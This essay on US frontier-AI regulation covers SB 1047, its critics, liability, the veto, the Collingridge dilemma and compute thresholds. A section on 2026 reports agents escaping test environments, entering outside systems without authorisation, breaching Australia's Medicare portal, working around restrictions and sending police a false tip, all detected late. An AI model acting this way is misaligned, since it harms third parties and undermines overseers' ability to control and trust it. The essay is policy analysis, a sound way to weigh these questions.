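Legislators dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its main jobs to an existing agency, but they kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. The board would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, called the board a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models", which makes it sound more powerful than it would have been, since developers would only have had to "consider" the guidance.

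The bill became stricter in one respect. Under the first draft, a developer that made a positive safety determination was exempt from most of the remaining duties. The final text dropped both the determination and the exemption, so a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous would still have needed a protocol, an auditor and a yearly statement.

### The campaign and its claims

Support for the bill did not follow party lines. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, a progressive nonprofit called Economic Security Project Action contributed the bill's proposal for a public computing cluster. Its opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, Andrew Ng, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune (2024) that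 the bill was "overly and arbitrarily restrictive", though she supported AI legislation in general.

The bill passed the legislature easily despite this opposition. The state Senate approved it 32–1 in May (Fortune, 2024). According to FastDemocracy's vote history, the Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day.

Opponents criticized different versions of the bill, so a claim that was accurate in spring could be wrong by September. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener the most detailed legal criticism on 2 August, two weeks before the last major amendments. A letter from House Democrats came later that month. According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, the letter's signatories thought developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist.

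| Claim | Made by | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers must certify under penalty of perjury | Andreessen Horowitz | True | False |
| Developers must follow federal guidance | House Democrats | True in most cases | False; they must consider it |
| A new division gets wide discretion | Andreessen Horowitz | True | Mostly false; a board approves rules |
| The bill creates liability beyond existing law | Andreessen Horowitz | True | True, but less so |
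| Duties apply even if the developer never sells the model | Andreessen Horowitz | True | True |
| The text requires no connection with California | Andreessen Horowitz | True | True |
| Strict standards apply even to a model's most basic functions | Newsom | Partly true | True |
| Developers must be able to shut down copies they no longer control | Li, Andreessen Horowitz | Unclear | False |
| Developers must predict every possible use | Li | False | False |
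| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator | False | False |

Li's claim about predicting every use is close to what the first draft required, since ruling out a hazardous capability is a demanding test, but a developer that failed it could still proceed with safeguards. The first draft's shutdown provision covered copies in the possession of "a person" without making clear who that person was, and Brookings found the June wording ambiguous too, so the critics had some excuse for their claims about shutdown. Y Combinator had less excuse for its claim about perjury, because perjury requires a knowing lie and, as Wiener pointed out, a wrong prediction about a model does not meet that standard.

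Wiener also made mistakes. He wrote that the bill covered only developers doing business in California, but neither text contains any version of that limit. He also claimed in his July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed. But the first draft allowed penalties without any harm, and Calvin's list of changes in August described the limit to harm or imminent risk as new.

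### Ng's electric motor

Most of the claims in the table concern drafting problems that a friendly legislator could have fixed, but no amendment would have resolved Ng's objection. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when it is used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, which would stop the production of blenders as well as bombs. A law about blenders or munitions can deal with the danger directly.

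Ng argues that AI models are in the same position. Their good uses vastly outnumber the bad ones, and no developer knows how to build a model that nobody can use for harm. People regularly get around commercial models' safeguards with prompts, and anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. He therefore thinks it is practically impossible for a developer to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, makes a similar argument about hammers, which is that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but doesn't dictate how hammers are made.

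The argument for regulating uses rather than models is a good one for fraud, discrimination and most other everyday harms. A bank that uses a model to turn down loans unlawfully is easy to find and already has a regulator. The model's developer may know nothing about the bank. For that reason, the European rules for general-purpose models and the American state laws leave most such harms to other statutes.

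The objection is weakest where it relies on regulators to deal with the dangerous application. A guided bomb has a manufacturer, a factory and a buyer, but someone who asks a chatbot for help spreading a disease has no product that a regulator could inspect beforehand. That leaves only criminal law, and Andreessen Horowitz rightly points out in its letter that federal law already forbids biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But prison deters some people much less than others, and convicting someone after a mass killing does not help the victims.

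Ng's point about safeguards also weakens his case, because a developer who can't reliably stop misuse after release has more reason to find out beforehand what the model could help someone do.

Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, answers Ng by pointing to cars, aeroplanes and medicines, whose makers can face liability. This reply does not address Ng's objection, because in Ng's terms a car is already an application. A better test is whether the law ever controls a general-purpose ingredient before anyone has put it to use.

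### Where the law already acts upstream

The law does regulate some ingredients, not only their uses. The European Union bars members of the public from buying hydrogen peroxide above a 12% concentration without a licence, because terrorists have made explosives from it, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Anyone can still buy weaker peroxide, for example to bleach their hair. In the United States a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or run a commercial reactor, even for peaceful purposes. Many companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before they ship, because some sequences could help to build a dangerous virus. Governments have encouraged this screening and, in some cases, made it a condition of research funding.

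Peroxide and synthetic DNA both have far more good uses than bad ones. The number of good uses therefore can't determine whether the law should regulate a product itself rather than its uses. It does affect how the law should regulate the product, because a ban on all peroxide would prevent many good uses, while a limit on strong peroxide prevents few.

How much the ingredient adds seems to matter more. A bomb maker can replace one company's motor with another's, but may be unable to make a bomb without a precursor. A model is more like the precursor the more it helps a person who already has a search engine and a library. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) cited an expert who tested a model for help with biological weapons and found that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. SB 1047 excluded publicly available information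 and harms that the model did not materially enable, so in principle it applied only where the model was more like a precursor.

The motor analogy therefore depends partly on how much extra help models are thought to give weapon makers. Someone who thinks they give a lot will see a precursor rather than a motor. Andreessen Horowitz comes close to accepting this. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by two of the firm's policy staff and one of its partners, proposes that the law focus on harmful uses until people better understand AI's marginal risks, which leaves room for a different answer later.

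The case for leaving models alone is strongest when there is another checkpoint between the model and the harm. A person with a model's recipe for a virus still needs DNA, equipment and skill, so screening DNA orders could stop an attack without any rule about models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences of this kind. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a person can use a model's output to attack a network without buying anything.

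A supplier also has to be able to tell customers apart. A DNA company can do this because it sees each order, but a motor manufacturer doesn't know where its motors end up. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is more like the DNA company, since it can see requests and refuse them. Once it releases the parameters for download, it can no longer do either, which is why the dispute over open-weight models became so bitter.

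Reactors are a different case, because a reactor can do terrible damage without anyone intending harm. The closest equivalent in SB 1047 is a model that, with little human oversight, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. If that happens inside the developer's own laboratory, there is no customer or application to regulate. But reactor rules are based on well-understood physics and past accidents, and in 2024 nobody could specify a safe model the way engineers can specify a safe cooling system. An optimist can fairly argue that a licence makes more sense when the authority issuing it knows what to check.

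The objection is persuasive against holding developers responsible for everything people do with a model, but much weaker against rules limited to mass casualties, especially rules about cyberattacks and models acting without supervision. SB 1047 covered only such harms, although its fourth category, "other grave harms", left the boundary vague.

### Liability for what strangers do

People who accept that the law should sometimes regulate models, not only their uses, can still object to SB 1047's method. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "rife with ambiguities". It argued that there was no agreed way to measure AI safety, so neither developers nor auditors could know what would satisfy a court, and startups would have to spend money on lawyers that they needed for computing. The firm particularly objected to the term "reasonable assurance", which the July text explained only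 as not requiring full or practical certainty. Ng also objected that developers would be held responsible for crimes committed by strangers.

Wiener replied that developers of any size could already face a lawsuit if a model contributed to harm. Under California's Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused their injury. A stranger's crime often breaks the link between the carelessness and the injury, but it is less likely to do so if the defendant should have foreseen it. Anyone injured can bring such a case, whereas only the attorney general could have sued for damages or penalties under SB 1047.

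The letter answers that existing liability is narrow, because most software comes with a contract, and California courts generally bar negligence claims for purely economic loss where a contract governs. That is true but is of little help with critical harms such as an epidemic, because the people who die have signed no contract with the developer and their deaths are not economic loss. The firm has a better case for a cyberattack that causes only financial damage.

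The firm was right that SB 1047 added to existing law, because the bill's duties began before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence case needs an injured person. The bill also added audits, incident reports and penalties tied to the cost of training, and it cancelled any contract in which a developer passed this liability on to its customers. Wiener called the new liability "profoundly smaller" than existing liability. That is fair if he meant who could sue and over what, but it leaves out the new duties. Brookings thought the bill largely clarified what reasonable care already required of developers.

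The change to reasonable care answered much of the complaint about vagueness. "Reasonable" is still imprecise, but drivers, doctors and engineers are all held to the same standard. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. This is the break-even comparison for a single precaution. If another month of testing would cost Tallis $20 million and lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in 100,000, the testing is worth only $5 million and Tallis can skip it. If it would lower the chance by one in 10,000, the testing is worth $50 million and skipping it would be careless.

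Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it suggests that a duty of care should bother an optimist less than most other rules do, because a developer doesn't owe much if catastrophe is very unlikely. An optimist could still worry that a jury would judge the odds after a disaster, when it would seem foreseeable, and that fixed duties, such as the yearly audit, cost the same however small the risk is.

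The final text made a developer responsible for harm done by others only if its model caused or "materially enabled" that harm. In Calvin's example, a developer would not be liable if a criminal modified its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. Ng's analogy of a motor manufacturer who is liable for every misuse of every motor therefore describes the final bill poorly, though it fits his reading of the earlier text somewhat better.

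Andreessen Horowitz has since set out its preferred approach in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The guide proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, with exceptions where the developer is clearly at fault, such as when it intentionally builds a product for wrongdoing. It acknowledges that the developer will often seem to be the "least cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply and so the one that should be liable under that principle. It rejects this conclusion, arguing that developers would protect themselves by making models refuse too much. Excessive refusal is a real problem, but a presumption that protects careless developers as well as careful ones would give developers less reason to take care than ordinary negligence law does now.

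In other places the guide is surprisingly close to SB 1047. If there has to be a statutory duty of care, Andreessen Horowitz wants it to apply only where a developer could reasonably have anticipated the harm and "meaningfully contributed to it", and it suggests that public officials, rather than private plaintiffs, should bring cases. The final bill included roughly both limits. The two still differ on the duties that apply before any harm occurs, but the firm has moved a little even there, since its published federal plan includes a national standard for model transparency.

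### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that he had told a software industry conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". In his message to the Senate, he focused more on the bill's design. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

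Newsom's veto message offers little support to people who think the risk is negligible. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing.

His first two reasons support opposite changes to the bill. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should be widened to cover them, whereas a burden on harmless uses would be a reason to narrow it. The complaint about harmless uses is a version of Ng's, and the law professor Mark Lemley raised a similar one in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, where he thought it overkill to apply such safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry. He would be right about a model that could only write poetry, which the final bill did not exempt, but hardly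 anyone spends $100 million on training such a model. The model that writes poems is usually the same one that answers questions about viruses, so a developer can't test it for one use and ignore the other.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the feature he had objected to in SB 1047: it applies to a frontier model regardless of how people use it.

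## Whether the rules came too early

On 27 August 2024, a day before the California Assembly passed SB 1047, eight business and policy groups asked Newsom to veto it. Their letter, R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), repeated the complaint that the bill regulated models instead of misuse. The groups also called the mass-casualty attacks the bill aimed to prevent "theoretical", but the damage to California's economy "all too real".

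The second complaint is that 2024 was too soon for California to write a law on frontier models, even if it will eventually need one. The case for waiting has four premises: the feared harms have not happened, nobody yet knows how to test for them, a law passed too soon is hard to undo, and waiting carries little risk.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, quotes a statement signed by AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, who objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

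Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about permanent government powers is a version of the third premise. Opponents rarely state the fourth premise, but the argument fails without it.

### What two quiet years can prove

The coalition was right that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because rare events are usually absent from short records.

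If the true chance of such an attack were 5% a year, two years would still pass without one about 90% of the time. If it were 0.1% a year, that figure would be 99.8%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would, after two quiet years, put the probability of the lower rate at only 52.5%. At 5% a year, it would take nearly 60 quiet years before the record became surprising by the usual statistical standard (less than a one-in-twenty chance). These calculations also assume that the models stay the same, but a record from 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

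The groups also cited academic research which concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. If true, this is somewhat reassuring about the risk of losing control of a model. But it does not address the attack the groups had just described, in which a person asks a model for help with a weapon, because the person supplies the intent and the model only needs useful knowledge.

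Still, the bill's drafters had no past disaster to study, so they had to guess which precautions would prevent one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he observed that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He mentioned an early British royal commission on the motor car that thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

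Opponents of early AI law can cite the dust. A legislature that had acted on the commission's fears would have burdened carmakers over a problem that tar soon solved, and would have done nothing about crashes or exhaust fumes. Supporters can cite the other half of the dilemma, which is that governments found it very hard to do much about cars once millions of people had built their lives around driving.

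The dilemma applies to laws as well as to technologies, since legislators can't foresee what a new law will do, and it becomes harder to remove as companies and officials adapt to it. The choice between acting early and waiting therefore depends on whether the law or the technology would be harder to reverse. American AI rules have so far been fairly easy to reverse. President Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. The EU's AI Act is harder to change, because amending it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. But the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed once thousands of people have downloaded it.

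Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and looking hard for signs that they are going wrong. That counts against a licensing system with its own agency and staff, but also against waiting with no way to notice trouble. A duty to report incidents fits the advice rather well.

### Rules that produce evidence

Supporters of the laws reply that the science is immature partly because outsiders see so little of the testing. Suppose three developers use different methods to test whether their models can help with a cyberattack, and a law requires them to publish their methods and results. Outside researchers can then compare them. If one of the models later helps with an attack that its developer's test had ruled out, everyone learns that the test was poor. Without the law, each company knows only its own results, and the public may never learn that a test failed.

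How well this answers the academics depends on how the law uses test results. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. If nobody can measure the risk, that rule would keep some harmless models off the market and allow the release of some dangerous ones with signed statements of compliance. A duty to publish test results depends much less on accurate measurement, since outsiders can learn even from a bad test what the company did and didn't check.

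The other reply is that some harms allow no second try. A legislature that waits for a disaster also has to wait for its own remedy to take effect. In Illinois, the audits start nearly 18 months after the governor's signature. Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, drew on his experience there in a speech he prepared, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He argued that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognise a threat but "fail to act until after a crisis".

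Warner's argument depends on the word "recognise". Intelligence agencies often have intercepts or informants to justify acting before an attack. If imagining a disaster were enough, the same reasoning would support a law against anything, so supporters need to explain what counts as evidence before the harm occurs.

### What the California report counted as evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, gives such an account. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The experts who reviewed the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about most of what this section covers. The final version appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

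Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with medicine, where policymakers can often rely on randomised trials. AI has no equivalent, and they concede that it lacks a "rigorous science of AI evaluation". So they count as evidence not only observed harms but also modelling, simulations, the history of other technologies, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By that standard, a legislature may act on a well-supported prediction before anyone has been harmed.

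The report thus accepts much of the academics' second premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Because the evidence is limited, it recommends "evidence-generating policy". It favours public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events after release. It also warns that early choices about a technology and its rules can lock in what follows, and that some harms could be irreversible, though experts disagree about how likely those harms are.

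A wider definition of evidence has a drawback, since simulations depend on their builders' assumptions, and a pessimist and an optimist will build different ones. The report makes a stronger case for collecting facts than for acting on forecasts. Li rejected SB 1047, the 2024 bill, but still helped make the case for disclosure, which does not mean she had come to support that bill. About three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, which put much of the case for disclosure into law.

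### The agent incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 there was more to observe, because developers had begun to run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar escapes during testing.

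In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and the case became a diplomatic matter. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune.

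That month Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Fortune reported, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

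These incidents show that models from leading developers act on real systems in ways their developers did not intend, and that the people affected may not find out until months later. Some of these actions would be crimes if a person did them. After 2026, it is hard to call a model acting outside its developer's control a theoretical problem.

These incidents do not show catastrophic harm. None came near the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage specified in the state laws, and none involved a biological weapon. The coalition's 2024 claim was about people misusing models to kill on a large scale, and a breached data portal doesn't refute it. The incidents also don't establish how often such cases occur. Nineteen would be alarming in a thousand agent runs but much less so in a billion, and because detection is slow, the true number could be higher than the published one.

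Optimists and pessimists can both fit the incidents into what they already believed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly behaved systems to fail on small jobs before anyone trusts them with big ones, and an optimist can read the incidents as those small failures, which did little harm. A pessimist would point out that nobody had entrusted these agents with an Australian health database. That is a fair objection to the optimists' account, which assumes that people decide how much access a system gets.

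The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, saying that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts should have made it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The incidents don't support a claim that strong. The organisations had better grounds for complaining that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure goes only as far as the companies allow.

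David Sacks drew the opposite lesson that month in his remark to CBS News about "a panic". His remark is defensible as a description of the damage so far, but the case for a reporting law doesn't depend on panic. If legislators are to wait for evidence, as opponents asked in 2024, the evidence has to reach them. In the Medicare case, it took about three months to reach the government whose system an agent had entered.

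The existing state laws might not have helped. SB 53 was already in force in June, but the critical safety incidents it lists are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A breach that injured nobody would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Legislators wrote that definition before they had seen cases like these. Opponents of early laws would have predicted this sort of mistake, but a legislature can correct it with an amendment.

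### The White House Accord and the blocked bill

President Trump's answer to the incidents was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term he ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence".) As Mascellino describes it, a company that trains and releases frontier models should have four layers of control:

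1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
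4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

As written, the accord goes further than the state laws in one respect. It calls for auditors to judge whether a company's controls work, whereas Illinois will have them check whether the company follows the statute and its own framework. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

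But the accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

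There is a respectable argument for starting with an accord rather than a law. If nobody is sure which controls work, companies can try several and drop the failures without asking a legislature to rewrite a statute, and lawmakers can later adopt whatever succeeded. But signing the accord undercuts the claim that it is too early for binding rules. Six companies have now agreed that an outside auditor can assess their safety controls. If an auditor can, the science is mature enough for a law that requires such an assessment, even if not yet for one that forbids release based on the result.

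The voluntary version also produces less public evidence, because the fourth layer sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board. An earlier federal effort had the same limitation. The White House met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about frontier model oversight, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the result. A company's leaders can also ignore the warnings they receive. Basu notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems.

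A mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, came before the Senate that same day. Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced it five days earlier. According to Roll Call, the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. If OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach in June, a 30-day deadline would have required the company to report it to the board by July.

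Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. On the day he introduced the bill, Warner had predicted that its passage "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Because one objection was enough to block the request, the outcome doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

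Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working with Republican and Democratic colleagues on his own catastrophic-risk bill. He objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, where he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that it did not deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also invoked the race with China and warned against legislating "hastily". Only the warning about haste concerns timing, and it is about how long Congress should debate a bill, not whether the danger exists yet. Another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called that day for mandatory national security testing before release.

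Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan bill had already stalled and that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. Schatz told reporters that if an AI catastrophe happened before then, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it.

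## Whether a training-compute threshold is arbitrary

SB 53 covers a model that took 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train and leaves out one that took 0.99 × 10^26, although nobody could tell the two apart by using them. Critics of frontier laws often call this line arbitrary, which can mean any of three things:

- every numerical line treats nearly identical cases differently;
- training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do;
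- what a model can do is a poor guide to the harm it will cause.

The complaint about numerical lines applies equally to speed limits and voting ages. Legislators accept it because a number lets people know in advance whether a rule applies to them. A fixed line also gives people a reason to stop just short of it. Tallis, the invented company, could halt its training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and lose almost nothing in quality, but to stay under the threshold it would have to stop there with every later model too.

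The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was about five times the compute used for a leading model at the time. It seems to have marked out the next generation of models, and nobody had found that anything dangerous happens at that level. That would matter little if compute tracked danger reasonably well, but in the other two complaints, which are specific to AI, critics argue that it does not.

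### Hooker's case against compute

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the measure in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, she argued that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that some of a model's abilities come from how people use it after training.

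In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 with 180 billion. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth as much compute.

Examples like this compare models from different years, so they are strong evidence against a fixed threshold. They are weaker evidence against using compute at all, because a developer who applies the same methods on a larger scale still usually gets a better model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes the simple proxy as steadily breaking down, but still calls compute from pre-training (the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text) a primary driver of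 capability. Hooker herself suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures.

### Compute as a first filter

In their main defence of thresholds, proponents concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards are appropriate. On this view, the threshold only has to make the list of models to test much shorter without excluding too many dangerous ones, and doesn't have to identify which models are dangerous.

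As an invented example, suppose developers release 200 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $2 million per model. Testing them all costs $400 million. If the ten largest models include four of the dangerous five, a compute threshold that selects only those ten finds four of the five for $20 million. The threshold works less well as smaller models catch up. If the ten largest later include only two of the dangerous five, the state spends the same $20 million and misses the other three.

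Belfield grants that regulating by capability, which is what regulators care about, would be more direct. But he explains that they would start with compute because developers know roughly how much a training run will take before it begins, while they often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

SB 53 loosely follows the two-stage design. Compute decides which models the law covers, and the developer's safety framework then deals with capability. But the developer sets its own capability thresholds and runs the tests, whereas Heim and Koessler envision a regulator in that role.

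*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats compute as one of several possible measures, another being the number of people a model reaches. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold. They also want a way to change thresholds over time, which could mean replacing the measure as well as the number.

In Europe, Erben and colleagues propose a method for defining, measuring and updating the EU's threshold, and Ansari reports that they would raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Their method covers only training. The AI Act's preamble already defines the total broadly, including the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Unlike the American state laws, the Act lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model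 poses no such risk, and lets the European Commission designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance or number of users.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need only a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same level of performance. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would then take:

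- 10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year;
- 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

At that rate, the compute needed for the same capability drops below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Two years later, the same capability would cost about $4 million, even if chips had not improved.

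The sixfold figure is an average over many benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. Some improvements may also help large models more than small ones. Even if the requirement fell only threefold a year, the capability would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, so the estimate would have to be very wrong for a fixed threshold to last long.

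Training runs have also been getting bigger, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

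One trend seems to justify a lower threshold and the other a higher one, and the right choice depends on which danger legislators fear. If they fear a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. A model that could give such help in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2028, even if better models exist by then, unless defences have improved. The threshold should rise with the largest models if legislators are worried about abilities nobody has seen before, because the world already has some experience of older models.

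SB 53 takes the second approach. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that the law should track the frontier and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. The Legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

A threshold can also adjust automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a definition that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, and found that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. The definition also wouldn't address older capabilities that now take less compute to achieve.

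### Reinforcement learning, distillation and computing at the time of use

According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of total compute when the EU drafted its law. Three other ways of improving a model have since become more important, and a count of training operations captures some of them better than others.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. A developer can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming this way without a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It also found that the acceleration roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning and to reasoning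 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though the timing doesn't prove that these caused it. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so the method is not much of a loophole, but it helps explain why two models with the same total training compute can differ widely in capability.

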